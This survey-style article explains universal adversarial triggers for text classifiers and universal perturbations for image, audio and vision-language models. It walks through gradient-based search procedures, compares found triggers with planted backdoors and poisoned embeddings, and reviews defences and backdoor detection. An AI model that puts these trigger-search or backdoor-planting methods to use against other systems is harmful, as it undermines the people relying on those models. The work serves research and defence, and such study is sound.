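# Universal adversarial triggers for text models: fixed strings found against frozen weights

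## What a universal trigger is, and how finding one differs from planting one

A universal adversarial trigger is a fixed string that, when added to almost any input, pushes a trained text model towards an output the attacker has chosen. For example, a program that sorts film reviews into positive and negative will call a glowing review negative when the string is placed in front of it, and the same string usually works on other reviews. The attacker searches through possible strings until one works, without changing the model's *weights*, the numbers set during training. Researchers call a model whose weights are held fixed a *frozen model*. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) defined these triggers and built a search for them in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*. Three years earlier, researchers working on images had found a single faint pixel pattern that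 changes a classifier's answer on most photographs.

A *backdoor* has much the same effect, but someone picks the string first and then alters the model or its training data until the string works. Such a string is a *planted trigger*, while one discovered without changing the model's weights is a *found trigger*. A person who later comes across a string that makes an otherwise well-behaved model misbehave cannot tell from the misbehaviour alone which kind it is.

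### The terms

A text model processes text as *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a list of numbers called an *embedding*, and all later computation uses these lists. The *loss* is a number that measures how far the model's output is from a target output, so it is small when the model gives the target a high probability. The *gradient* of the loss measures how the loss would change if any one number in the computation changed slightly.

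Training uses the gradient to adjust the weights so that the loss on correct answers falls. A trigger search keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient to find how the trigger's embeddings should change to make the attacker's chosen output more likely. This is harder for text than for images because tokens, unlike pixel values, can't be adjusted slightly. The search has to swap whole tokens, and the gradient is only a guide to which swaps are worth trying.

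The attacker needs *white-box access* to compute such gradients, meaning the ability to read the weights and compute backwards through them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses the term only for attackers who know everything about the system, including its training data. A trigger search does not require that much knowledge. A *black-box* attacker, by contrast, can at most send inputs and read the answers.

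*Held-out inputs* are inputs that played no part in the search. A string tuned on a few hundred reviews might exploit quirks of those reviews, so a claim that it is universal needs testing on others. Wallace and colleagues searched for triggers on one portion of each classification dataset and tested them on another. The usual measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of tested inputs on which the trigger produces the attacker's intended output. In this literature, "universal" means that this rate is high across inputs of a given kind, though rarely 100 percent.

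### One input, many inputs, many models

In most adversarial attacks, the attacker computes a small change that makes the model err on one input, and has to start again for the next. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) compares this with using a universal change on images. An input-specific change requires a new optimisation for every picture, with full knowledge of the model each time, whereas a universal change is computed beforehand and only has to be added to the picture. For text, anyone who has the string can use it without skill or access to the model's internals, as Wallace and colleagues pointed out, so thousands of people can use the result of one person's search.

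A trigger *transfers* if it succeeds on a model it was not optimised against. Universality instead means working on many inputs to one model, and neither property implies the other. A string may work on nearly every input to the model it came from and fail on a similar model, while a change made for a single picture may fool several classifiers. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues called their perturbations "doubly universal" because they had both properties to some extent. For an attacker without the target's weights, transfer matters most, because it lets them find a trigger on their own model and use it against the target.

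### The two problems

Write $f_\theta$ for a model with weights $\theta$, $x$ for an input, $t$ for a trigger, $t;x$ for the two joined together, and $\tilde y$ for the output that the attacker wants. A made-to-measure attack looks for a $t$ that gives $f_\theta(t;x)=\tilde y$ for one particular $x$. Finding a universal trigger means minimising an average instead:

$$t^{*}=\arg\min_{t}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[L(\tilde y,\ f_\theta(t;x))\big]$$

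Here $L$ is the loss, $D$ is the kind of input under attack (film reviews, say), and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over those inputs. Wallace and colleagues set the problem up this way in 2019, and *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses the same objective.

For planting, Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings*, give a formula with two terms. In the notation above it reads:

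$$\theta^{*}=\arg\min_{\theta'}\ \Big\{\mathbb{E}_{y\neq\tilde y}\big[\mathbb{1}\{\hat f_{\theta'}(t;x)\neq\tilde y\}\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[L_{\text{clean}}(f_{\theta'}(x),\ f_\theta(x))\big]\Big\}$$

The first term is the share of inputs on which the trigger fails, where $\hat f$ is the label the model predicts. It covers only inputs whose true label $y$ differs from $\tilde y$, since the rest need no attack. The second term measures how far the altered model's outputs drift from the original model's on inputs without the trigger, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that drift. Because this term compares outputs with the original model's rather than with the correct answers, an ideal planter preserves the original model's mistakes.

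Finding a trigger means searching for a string $t$ while the weights $\theta$ stay fixed, whereas planting one means changing $\theta$ to make a chosen $t$ work. *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?* (2020) makes this symmetry explicit by applying the term "adversarial perturbation", until then used for small changes to inputs, to small changes in the weights.

Finding has no second term because behaviour on clean inputs cannot change while the weights stay fixed. However, a finder is limited to strings that already work on the model. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 125 trillion three-token strings, and the formula does not guarantee that any of them works well. A planter can start from almost any string and adjust the model to respond to it. *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) distinguishes a natural susceptibility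 from an artificial vulnerability, which is built to respond to a change that the attacker has picked.

### A model that adds up word scores

A very simple sentiment model might store one score for each word, add up the scores in a review, and label the review "positive" if the total is above zero. Suppose four positive reviews have totals of +1, +2, +3 and +6, and the most negative word in the vocabulary scores −4. An attacker who can read the scores and may add one word can't do better than adding that one.

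Now suppose a different attacker can edit the model. The attacker picks a word that reviewers rarely use. Its score is 0, so adding it to a review has no effect until the attacker changes the score to −10.

| Review's own total | With the found word (−4) | With the planted word (−10) |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | −3 | −9 |
| +2 | −2 | −8 |
| +3 | −1 | −7 |
| +6 | +2 | −4 |

The found word flips three of the four reviews, an attack success rate of 75 percent. The planted word flips all four, and reviews without it keep the same totals as before. When the target is "negative", a common loss is $\log(1+e^{s})$, where $s$ is a review's total. Its average over the four reviews is 3.12 with no trigger, 0.65 with the found word and less than 0.005 with the planted one.

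The finder can get past three by using two copies of the −4 word, which bring the last review down to −2, but this makes the trigger longer and more conspicuous. Wallace and colleagues describe the same trade-off in real models, where longer triggers work better but are harder to hide.

If the found word is "dreadful", it arguably doesn't count as an attack, because adding it to a review really does make the text more negative, and a model that responds to it is to some extent correct. A high success rate is surprising only if the trigger should not affect the answer. Wallace and colleagues barred sentiment words from their search for this reason. Arockiaraj and colleagues allowed them, and even simple methods then lowered accuracy sharply. Their classifier labelled 91 percent of positive reviews correctly. Putting the word "bad" three times in front of each review cut that to 38 percent.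 Picking the best of some randomly sampled words cut it to 11 percent, close to the 9 percent reached by the gradient search, which settled on plainly negative words.

The toy model also makes universality look easier than it is. Its scores add, so a given word shifts every review's score by the same amount, and any strong word is automatically universal. In a neural network, a word's effect depends on the words around it, so researchers had to discover by experiment that one string can still work on most inputs.

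The planted half of the example closely resembles a real attack. Yang, Li and colleagues took a working classifier and replaced only the embedding of one rare word. An input without that word never uses the altered embedding, so its output is exactly the same as before, and the second term of the planting formula is zero. The word has to be rare because, as Kurita and colleagues note, a common word such as "the" would set off the backdoor in unrelated texts and give it away. Attackers more often retrain the whole model on doctored data, which can preserve its ordinary behaviour only approximately.

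### What each attacker needs, and who could notice

To find and use a trigger, an attacker needs a sample of the kind of input to attack, a way to insert the string into that input, and usually access to the model's weights. Triggers can transfer between models, so an attacker without the target's weights can search on a substitute. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) also lists universal attacks on images that need only black-box access.

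An attacker who plants a trigger has to alter the training data, the training code or the weights, and then normally has to get the string into the input as well. Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoor attacks as the only ones in the literature that require control of both training and test data. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov conclude that, for a pixel pattern that forces a wrong label, planting the trigger is strictly worse for the attacker than finding one, which achieves the same effect without changing the model.

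Attackers plant a trigger rather than find one mainly because planting lets them choose what the trigger is and what it does. Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, call a universal perturbation a "ghost" backdoor, an intrinsic property of a model that nobody tampered with. Its form depends on the model rather than the attacker, and it usually succeeds far less often than a planted backdoor. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov add that a planted trigger can be as small as a single pixel and can switch a model to a different task. Planting normally requires control of both the model and its input, but one of their backdoors works without an edited input. It makes a model classify every review containing a certain name as positive, so an innocent reviewer who mentions the name sets it off.

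Comparing the weights with a trusted copy or auditing the training data won't reveal a found trigger, because the attacker changes neither. The evidence is in the input, where a person may notice the odd string or a filter may flag it.

Planting a trigger leaves more to detect than finding one does, but Gao and colleagues stress that accuracy on ordinary test data cannot expose a backdoor, since it stays dormant until its trigger appears. *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) considers how the company running the model, or its users, might still discover one. The company can screen inputs by *perplexity*, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. When the researchers deleted each word of a review in turn, deleting a rare planted word always gave a perplexity in the lowest tenth of the results, so such a word is easy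 to identify. A whole innocuous sentence passes this check, but users may set off the backdoor by accident, because parts of the sentence can also work. One planted sentence about seeing a film with friends flipped the model's classification of 96 percent of reviews, and two everyday fragments of it flipped 94 and 93 percent. The same fragments flipped about 7 percent on a model without the backdoor.

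The evidence is mixed on whether someone who can inspect the weights can detect a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions and for certain training methods, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will reveal, even if the inspector has both the weights and the training data. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) treats an easier case, in which the attacker does not construct the weights directly, and recovers a trigger by comparing a fine-tuned model (one given further training for a particular purpose) with the model it started from. The paper calls the result a "trigger-equivalent token", because training a model to respond to one string plausibly makes it respond to near-variants too. A search of a backdoored model can therefore return an *unintended trigger*,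 a string that nobody planted but that sets off the planted behaviour.

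## One pixel pattern that fools an image classifier on most images

An image classifier takes a picture as a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel, and returns a label such as "banana" or "toaster". In 2016 Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues showed that adding one faint pattern of numbers to almost any photograph changes the label a trained classifier gives it. Researchers call such a pattern a *universal perturbation*. It is the image counterpart of a universal trigger, and it also works on a frozen model.

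A universal perturbation $v$ has to meet two conditions:

$$\|v\|_p\le\xi\qquad\text{and}\qquad\mathbb{P}_{x\sim\mu}\big(\hat k(x+v)\neq\hat k(x)\big)\ge 1-\delta$$

Here $\mu$ is the kind of photograph under attack, $x$ is one such photograph, and $\hat k(x)$ is the label the classifier gives it. The first condition limits the size of the pattern to $\xi$. The researchers measured size in two ways. The max-norm ($p=\infty$) is the largest change to any single number, which they capped at 10 on a scale from 0 to 255. The Euclidean norm ($p=2$) is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which they capped at 2,000, about 4 percent of the norm of an average photograph. Under either limit, the pattern is nearly invisible to people.

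The second condition is that the *fooling rate*, the share of photographs whose label changes, must be at least $1-\delta$. If $\delta$ is 0.2, for instance, the fooling rate must be at least 80 percent. A change to any other label counts.

### How the search works

The search starts from a blank pattern and a set of sample images, and takes the images one at a time:

1. Add the current pattern to the image. If the label has already changed, go on to the next image.
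2. Otherwise, find the smallest extra push that changes the label: $\Delta v=\arg\min_r\|r\|_2$ such that $\hat k(x+v+r)\neq\hat k(x)$.
3. Add this push to the pattern. If the sum exceeds the size limit, replace it with the nearest pattern that respects the limit, a step known as projection. Under the max-norm, this means clipping every number in the pattern to between $-\xi$ and $\xi$.

After each full pass, the attacker measures the fooling rate on the sample and stops once it reaches $1-\delta$. Nobody can solve step 2 exactly for a neural network, so the researchers used DeepFool, an approximate method. It treats the boundary between two labels as flat near the image, steps across it, and repeats until the label changes.

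One pass is rarely enough, because a push that changes the label of one image can undo an earlier push for another. If images have only two pixels, for example, image A might change label once its first pixel has risen by at least 6, and image B once its second pixel has risen by at least 2 more than its first. The push for A gives the pattern (6, 0). The smallest push that then flips B lowers the first pixel by 4 and raises the second by 4, which gives (2, 4), and A goes back to its old label. The second pass ends at (4, 6) and the third at (5, 7). Later passes approach (6, 8), which fools the classifier on both images and is within a max-norm limit of 10, though no pattern fools it on both under a limit of 7.

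Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues point out in *Universal Adversarial Training* (2018) that the search is not guaranteed to converge. It also does not look for the smallest pattern that works, and its result depends on the order of the images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran it on one network with five different orders and got five patterns that looked similar, but the normalised inner product of any two (1 for identical patterns, 0 for perpendicular ones) never exceeded 0.1. A single classifier therefore has many universal perturbations, which later became a problem for defenders.

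### Results on six networks

The researchers attacked six networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They searched for patterns using 10,000 training images and measured the fooling rate on 50,000 held-out ones. The held-out rate ranged from 77.8 to 93.7 percent under the max-norm limit, within two points of the rate on the search images, and from 82.0 to 90.3 percent under the Euclidean limit. The size of the patterns alone does not explain these rates. On the network CaffeNet, a random pattern with a Euclidean norm of 2,000 changed the labels of only about 10 percent of images, compared with 85 percent for the universal pattern.

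The search needs little data. With only 500 images, one for every two classes, it produced a pattern that fooled the GoogLeNet network on more than 30 percent of the held-out images.

The researchers then tried each pattern on the other five networks. In the table below, rows show the network a pattern came from, columns show the network under attack, and entries are fooling rates in percent under the max-norm limit.

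| Pattern from | VGG-19 | VGG-16 | ResNet-152 | GoogLeNet | CaffeNet | VGG-F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 77.8 | 73.5 | 58.0 | 53.6 | 57.2 | 64.0 |
| VGG-16 | 73.1 | 78.3 | 63.4 | 56.5 | 55.8 | 63.4 |
| ResNet-152 | 45.5 | 47.0 | 84.0 | 50.5 | 46.3 | 46.3 |
| GoogLeNet | 39.8 | 39.2 | 45.5 | 78.9 | 43.8 | 46.2 |
| CaffeNet | 39.9 | 39.9 | 48.0 | 47.7 | 93.3 | 74.0 |
| VGG-F | 42.1 | 42.1 | 47.4 | 48.4 | 71.8 | 93.7 |

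Every pattern also fooled networks other than the one it was computed on, but the rates varied widely. VGG-16 and VGG-19 have closely related designs, and a pattern from either worked almost as well on the other. The VGG-19 pattern fooled every other network on more than half of the images, while the GoogLeNet pattern never reached 50 percent on any other network. Transfer rates also depended on direction. The VGG-16 pattern fooled VGG-F on 63.4 percent of images, but the VGG-F pattern fooled VGG-16 on only 42.1 percent. The choice of substitute network therefore matters to an attacker who can't see the target's weights.

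The fooling rate also rises when a pattern turns a wrong label into a right one, so Shafahi and colleagues reported accuracy instead. They also replaced the image-by-image search with a simpler one that uses the gradient to raise the classifier's average loss on a batch of images at a time. They capped the loss on each image so that the search couldn't raise the average just by making the classifier extremely wrong on one image. Without a pattern, GoogLeNet labelled 69.7 percent of held-out images correctly. After ten passes over the same 5,000 images, the original search lowered this to 40.7 percent, and the gradient search lowered it to 19.8 percent in about a twentieth of the time.

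The 2016 figures understate how vulnerable these networks are. *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) lists later methods with fooling rates of up to 97.4 percent on VGG-16, compared with 78.3 percent for the original search. One method that uses none of the classifier's training images still reaches 89.5 percent.

### Why one pattern works on so many images

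The new labels that images receive partly explain why one pattern fools the classifier on most of them. For each original label, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues recorded which new label most of its images received after they added the pattern. On GoogLeNet, the labels fell into separate clusters, and within a cluster most images moved to the same *dominant label*. The researchers had not chosen these labels, since the search accepts any change of label. They suggest that dominant labels occupy large regions of the space of possible images, so adding the pattern is likely to move an image into one of those regions.

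They also offered a geometric explanation. The *decision boundary* is the set of images on which a classifier is evenly split between two labels, and the smallest push that changes an image's label runs perpendicular to it. If these directions were unrelated from image to image, the best universal pattern would be no better than random noise, which needs a Euclidean norm of about 20,000 to change a typical image's label. The universal pattern needs only a tenth of that. The researchers computed the smallest push for many images and found that most of them lie close to a small set of shared directions. To test whether this matters, they added a random mixture of the 100 main directions, scaled to a norm of 2,000, to new images. This changed the labels of nearly 38 percent of them, compared with 10 percent for random noise and 85 percent for the full search, which picks the best direction instead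 of a random one.

A year later, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, concluded that shared directions were not enough to explain why such faint patterns work. If boundaries are flat, their theorem guarantees that a pattern of a certain size will work, but that size grows with $\sqrt m$, where $m$ is the number of shared directions. For a linear classifier, $m$ is one less than the number of labels, but for deep networks it is typically larger than the number of labels, which makes the guaranteed size much bigger than the patterns it would have to explain.

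The missing ingredient was curvature. Where the boundary bends towards an image, a shorter push reaches it. If it bends in the same directions around most images, the theory guarantees a universal pattern with a norm of roughly

$$\frac{\kappa^{-1}}{\sqrt m}+\kappa^{-1/2}$$

where $\kappa$ measures the curvature and $m$ is now the number of curved directions. The more sharply the boundary bends, the smaller the pattern can be. The researchers estimated the curved directions of a small network from only 100 images. Random patterns made from these directions fooled nearly 85 percent of held-out images, about as many as the 2016 search, which needed at least 2,000 images. The curved directions also overlapped between networks, which would explain why patterns transfer.

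This is strong evidence about where universal perturbations lie, but it leaves open what role the curved directions play in classification. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, moved images along these directions and tracked the score for each class. Moving along one direction made the network classify pictures of all kinds as frogs. A picture of a deer, for example, was classified as a frog once it had acquired faint diamond-shaped stripes. Along another direction, the network stopped recognizing frogs. The effect of each direction hardly depended on the rest of the picture, much as a word in the toy sentiment model shifts every review's total by the same amount. Jetley and colleagues argue that networks rely on these same directions to classify ordinary images correctly, so suppressing them makes the network less accurate. This account also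 helps explain dominant labels, since a push along a "frog" direction should make the network label most images "frog".

In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) gave a network an image, a universal pattern made to produce the label "sea lion", and the sum of the two, and compared the scores for all classes. The scores for the sum correlated closely with those for the pattern alone and hardly at all with those for the image alone. In effect, the pattern supplied the features the network classified, and the photograph acted as noise. With a perturbation made for a single image, the correlations were reversed. A universal pattern without a chosen target gave a weaker version of the sea lion result. The researchers also made targeted patterns with unrelated images, and these worked about as well as patterns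 made with the original training data, as expected if the photographs act only as noise.

A pattern can also disrupt classes whose images were not used to find it. In *CD-UAP*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) wanted a pattern that would disrupt only five of the 100 classes in a standard dataset. When they searched on images from those five classes alone, accuracy fell by 63 points on the five and by 54 points on the other 95. To reduce the drop on the other classes to 17 points, they had to add a penalty for damaging them, which also reduced the drop on the five chosen classes to 49.

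*On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (Park, Wei and colleagues, 2021) compared universal patterns with perturbations made for single images, both aimed at a chosen target class. When magnified, the universal patterns contained recognisable shapes, such as birds, cat heads and the outlines of cars, and the most recognisable parts accounted for most of the effect. The universal patterns also kept some of their effect when shifted sideways, whereas a perturbation made for one image fell to chance level after a shift of more than eight pixels.

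The evidence so far favours the feature account. Park and colleagues then measured how much a network could learn from the perturbations. They gave each training image a random target class, added a perturbation aimed at that class and relabelled the image to match, so that only the perturbation linked the image to its label. They trained a new network on this data and tested it on ordinary images from ten classes. It got 74.5 percent right when the perturbations had been made for single images, but only 23.2 percent when they were universal, compared with 10 percent for guessing. Universal perturbations also transferred less well to other networks.

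A universal pattern therefore resembles its target class more than an image-specific perturbation does, but contains less of the information that networks use to recognise that class. This seems to be because a pattern that has to work against any background can use only a few strong cues. The result also fits poorly with the 2016 paper's emphasis on transfer, because universality is apparently not what makes universal patterns transfer.

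The geometric and feature accounts are compatible. Jetley and colleagues connect them by showing that the directions in which the boundary bends are also those the network uses to tell classes apart.

### Training a network to resist

An obvious defence is to train the network on images that contain universal perturbations. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed ten patterns for VGG-F, added one of them at random to about half of the training images, and trained the network for five more passes over the data. A new pattern computed for the retrained network fooled it on 76.2 percent of images, down from 93.7 percent before retraining. When they repeated the whole procedure with ten new patterns, the rate rose to 80.0 percent, and further rounds never brought it below 76.2 percent.

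The defence fails because the patterns are diverse. A network can learn to ignore ten of them while many others in the same curved directions still work, according to the 2017 analysis by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. A better defence has to keep producing new patterns as the network changes, which is slow if each one requires a full search.

Shafahi and colleagues got around this by keeping a single pattern throughout training and updating it a little at each step. Their objective has the network and the attacker pulling in opposite directions:

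$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\|v\|_p\le\xi}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}L\big(y_i,\ f_\theta(x_i+v)\big)$$

For each batch of images, universal adversarial training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower the loss and then adjusts the pattern $v$ to raise it. This doubles the computation needed for training. An AlexNet trained in the ordinary way on ImageNet labelled 56.4 percent of clean images correctly, but only 3.9 percent under a universal attack. After universal adversarial training, it scored 49.5 percent on clean images and 42.0 percent under a new attack computed against that network. A variant that adds almost no computation to ordinary training reached 28.3 percent under attack. With a larger network, ResNet-101, accuracy under attack rose from 7.2 to 74.4 percent.

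Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, split each batch of images into small groups and trained the network on the worst pattern they could find for each group. The worst single pattern for all images cannot do more damage than a separate worst pattern for each image, and the damage from a pattern shared by a group falls in between. Training against group patterns therefore limits the damage from universal ones, with less computation than a full universal search.

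The researchers measured how large a universal pattern must be, in max-norm, to make the network misclassify 75 percent of images. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, their training raised this size from 8.4 to 15.0 with no loss of accuracy. Allowing accuracy to drop from 77.6 to 72.7 percent raised it to 25.6, a size at which the pattern is clearly visible. These sizes come from the strongest attack they ran, so a better attack might succeed with a smaller pattern.

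Neither defence does much against perturbations made for single images. One of Shafahi and colleagues' hardened networks, trained on a small dataset of ten classes, classified 91.8 percent of images correctly under a universal attack but 17.2 percent under an image-specific one. Mummadi and colleagues suggest this is because an attacker who knows the image can erase what is there, for example by blurring the edges of a windowsill. A universal pattern can only add structure, because its maker does not know what the image will contain, and the network learns to discount this structure.

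### Stickers and sounds

Adding a faint pattern to every pixel normally requires access to the image file, although Mummadi and colleagues mention an attack in which a translucent sticker on the camera lens has much the same effect. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, dropped the requirement that the change be invisible. Their attack replaces a small part of the scene with a conspicuous patch, which anyone can print and put next to an object. They trained the patch to maximise

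$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,l,\,s}\big[\log\Pr(\tilde y\mid A(p,x,l,s))\big]$$

where $A(p,x,l,s)$ is the picture $x$ with patch $p$ pasted in at location $l$, at a scale and rotation given by $s$. Averaging over pictures makes the patch universal, and averaging over placements lets it work wherever it happens to lie.

In a demonstration by Brown and colleagues, VGG-16 labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97 percent confidence. With the printed patch on the table, it labelled the scene "toaster" with 99 percent confidence. A photograph of a real toaster, pasted in at the same sizes, worked much less well. They think the patch works because it is more striking than any real object. Training pictures often contain several objects but have only one label, so the network learns to label the most striking one. A patch trained on four networks also worked on a fifth. It had some effect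 on a commercial phone app, but only when it filled much of the picture.

Sound can be perturbed much as an image can, because a recording is also a long list of numbers that an attacker can change slightly. Abdoli, Hafemann and colleagues (2019) applied the 2016 search to audio classifiers in *Universal Adversarial Audio Perturbations*. They also devised a method that works on batches of recordings and succeeds more often than that search when samples are scarce, sometimes with only one recording from the target dataset. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems*, Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2019) found a barely audible noise that makes the speech recogniser DeepSpeech transcribe most recordings wrongly. The noise also worked to a significant extent on a recogniser with a different design. This attack is closer to the untargeted image attack than to the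 toaster sticker, because it only has to cause a wrong transcript, which is easier than causing a particular one.

### Vision-language models

Older image attacks still matter for the many current models that accept pictures together with text and answer in words, as Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026) explain in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*. Such a model has an *image encoder*, a network that turns the picture into lists of numbers, which the model combines with the text. Developers often train the encoder on images first, and it can inherit the weaknesses of ordinary image classifiers. A perturbation designed for a classifier can therefore mislead the encoder, and the error passes to the rest of the model. Images are also the main target of research on these models, and 58 of the 65 attack and vulnerability studies tabulated in the survey involve images or video.

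Misleading the encoder is still far from a universal attack on the whole model. A classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, and under the 2016 definition any wrong label counts as a success. An attacker who wants a vision-language model to produce a particular answer needs a pattern that works across questions as well as pictures. Transfer should be harder too, since two such models can differ in their encoders, their language models and the way they combine the two. Even among plain classifiers, the GoogLeNet pattern lost almost half its fooling rate on another network. Success on one vision-language model is therefore weak evidence that the same image will work on another.

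### What does not carry over to text

Two steps of the image search have no direct equivalent for text because tokens can't be adjusted slightly. Adding the smallest push to a token's embedding would usually give a point that matches no token, and clipping the result would not produce a token either.

A text trigger adds words that anyone can read, whereas the limit $\xi$ keeps a pixel pattern faint across the whole picture. The trigger is more like the toaster sticker, which is also conspicuous and leaves the rest of the input unchanged. Brown and colleagues argued that being conspicuous need not stop an attack, because many systems process inputs that no person checks, and people who do notice a sticker may take it for art. The first reason applies equally to text, but the second is weaker because a string of unrelated words in the middle of a film review is hard to mistake for the reviewer's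 writing.

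## The 2019 search for text triggers, tested on sentiment and entailment

An attacker can't adjust a word slightly, so Wallace and colleagues used the gradient only to shortlist replacements, which they then tried on the model. They tested the method on two classification tasks, telling positive film reviews from negative ones and deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

### The search, step by step

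The attacker first chooses how many words the trigger will have and which label the model should give. The search then runs as follows:

1. Start with a filler such as "the the the" and put it in front of every text in a batch of examples.
2. Run the model on the batch and compute the loss for the target label. Then compute the gradient of this loss with respect to each trigger word's embedding, averaged over the batch.
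3. For each position in the trigger, use the gradient to estimate how the loss would change if another word took that position. Do this for every word in the vocabulary and keep the most promising words as candidates.
4. Go through the positions from left to right. Put each candidate in place, run the model on the batch, and keep the word that gives the lowest actual loss.
5. Repeat with new batches until the trigger stops improving.

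Step 4 can also use a *beam search*, which keeps several of the best partial triggers instead of one. A word ranked second for the first position can then still end up in the final trigger if it combines well with later words.

The estimate in step 3 is a first-order Taylor approximation. If $e$ is the embedding of the current word and $e'$ that of a possible replacement, then

$$L(e')\approx L(e)+(e'-e)^{\top}\nabla_e L$$

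The search ranks words by the last term, and lower is better. Computing this term takes one dot product per word, and for all the models in the study, scoring the whole vocabulary took less computation than running the model once. With a three-word trigger and a vocabulary of 50,000 words, trying every replacement of one word would take 150,000 runs of the model per batch. The estimate reduces this to one forward pass, one backward pass and a few dozen runs to check the candidates.

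The starting string makes little difference. Wallace and colleagues also started from the word nearest the average embedding and from several random strings, and ended with a similar loss each time. They concluded that many different triggers work, which is also true of image patterns. Checking many candidates instead of only the top one improved the results greatly, while beam search added little or nothing for classification. Arockiaraj and colleagues reran the 2019 code on film reviews and found that beam search helped modestly. Their trigger cut accuracy on positive reviews to 13 percent without beam search and 9 percent with it.

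### One replacement by hand

Suppose that embeddings have only two numbers, that the current word is at (0, 0), and that the average gradient there is (−2, 1). A small increase in the first number lowers the loss by about twice the increase, and a small increase in the second raises the loss by about the same amount as the increase. The vocabulary contains three possible replacements, A, B and C. To check the gradient's estimates, suppose the real loss at $(a,b)$ is $5-2a+b+3b^2$, whose gradient at (0, 0) is also (−2, 1).

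| Word | Embedding | Estimated change in loss | True loss | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | (0, 0) | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| A | (1, 0) | −2 | 3 | −2 |
| B | (0, 1) | +1 | 9 | +4 |
| C | (1, −1) | (−2)(1) + (1)(−1) = −3 | 5 | 0 |

C has the best estimate but doesn't lower the loss at all, and the best choice is A. The gradient describes the slope at the current word, so it misses the $3b^2$ term, which is flat at that point and steep further away. Swapping a word often means a long jump from one embedding to another, so the slope at the start can be a poor guide to the loss at the end.

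The ranking favours words far from the current one. A fourth word at (2, −2) would have an estimate of −6, twice as good as C's, but a true loss of 11. Triggers of several words add another source of error. The search computes the gradients for all positions before it changes any of them, so after it replaces the first word, its estimates for the second are still based on the old first word. Running the model on each candidate corrects both kinds of error if the shortlist includes a good word.

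### HotFlip and a parallel attack

The estimate came from an attack on single texts. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, attacked classifiers that read text one character at a time. They wrote each character as a *one-hot vector*, a list of zeros with a single 1 at that character's place in the alphabet. Changing character $a$ to character $b$ removes the 1 at $a$ and adds one at $b$, so the estimated change in the loss is

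$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_b}-\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_a}$$

Multiplying a one-hot vector by the embedding table selects one embedding, so by the chain rule this difference equals $(e_b-e_a)^{\top}\nabla_e L$, the same expression Wallace and colleagues used for words.

HotFlip worked very well on characters. It made a classifier that sorts news articles into four topics give a wrong label with at least 90 percent confidence for more than 90 percent of articles. With a threshold of 50 percent confidence, it changed only about 4 percent of the characters on average. Words were much harder, because replacing "good" with "bad" changes what a review means. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore allowed only replacements with a similar embedding and the same part of speech. Under these rules, they could change the model's label for only 41 film reviews, 2 percent of those it had classified correctly.

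The trigger search avoids this difficulty by changing only the words it adds to the original text. It also removes a limitation that *White-to-Black* (2019) identifies in HotFlip, which attacks each new text without using the results of earlier attacks. The search averages the gradient over a batch, so it tends to select words that work on many reviews at once.

Behjati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, in *Universal Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, developed a different search in parallel. Two of them had worked on the 2016 image attack, and their method stays closer to it. It moves each trigger word's embedding a step along the gradient, as if it were a set of pixels, then picks the word whose embedding points in the most similar direction, without checking the loss. In the example above, a step that lowers the loss leads from (0, 0) towards (2, −1). The word closest in direction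 is C, so the method would choose C even though it doesn't lower the loss.

Wallace and colleagues tried a similar approach and found that it converged more slowly. Arockiaraj and colleagues found that a nearest-word search left accuracy on positive reviews at 68 percent, compared with 9 percent for the full search. On most of their entailment tests, the nearest-word search did about as well as the full search.

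The simpler method still sharply reduced the accuracy of the LSTM classifiers that Behjati and colleagues attacked. An LSTM is a kind of *recurrent* network, which reads a text word by word and updates a running summary. The basic LSTM labelled 93.4 percent of news articles correctly. Adding one word found by this method to the start of each article cut this to 49.7 percent, and adding three words cut it to 25.4 percent, about what a classifier would score by assigning every article to the same one of four topics. Adding five random words reduced accuracy by only about 5 percent.

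The effect of a single word depended heavily on the network and the word's position. One word lowered the basic LSTM's accuracy by 44 points at the start of the article but by only 5 at the end. Two variants that draw on more of the running summary lost at most 5 points when one word was added at the start, though three words brought both below 30 percent.

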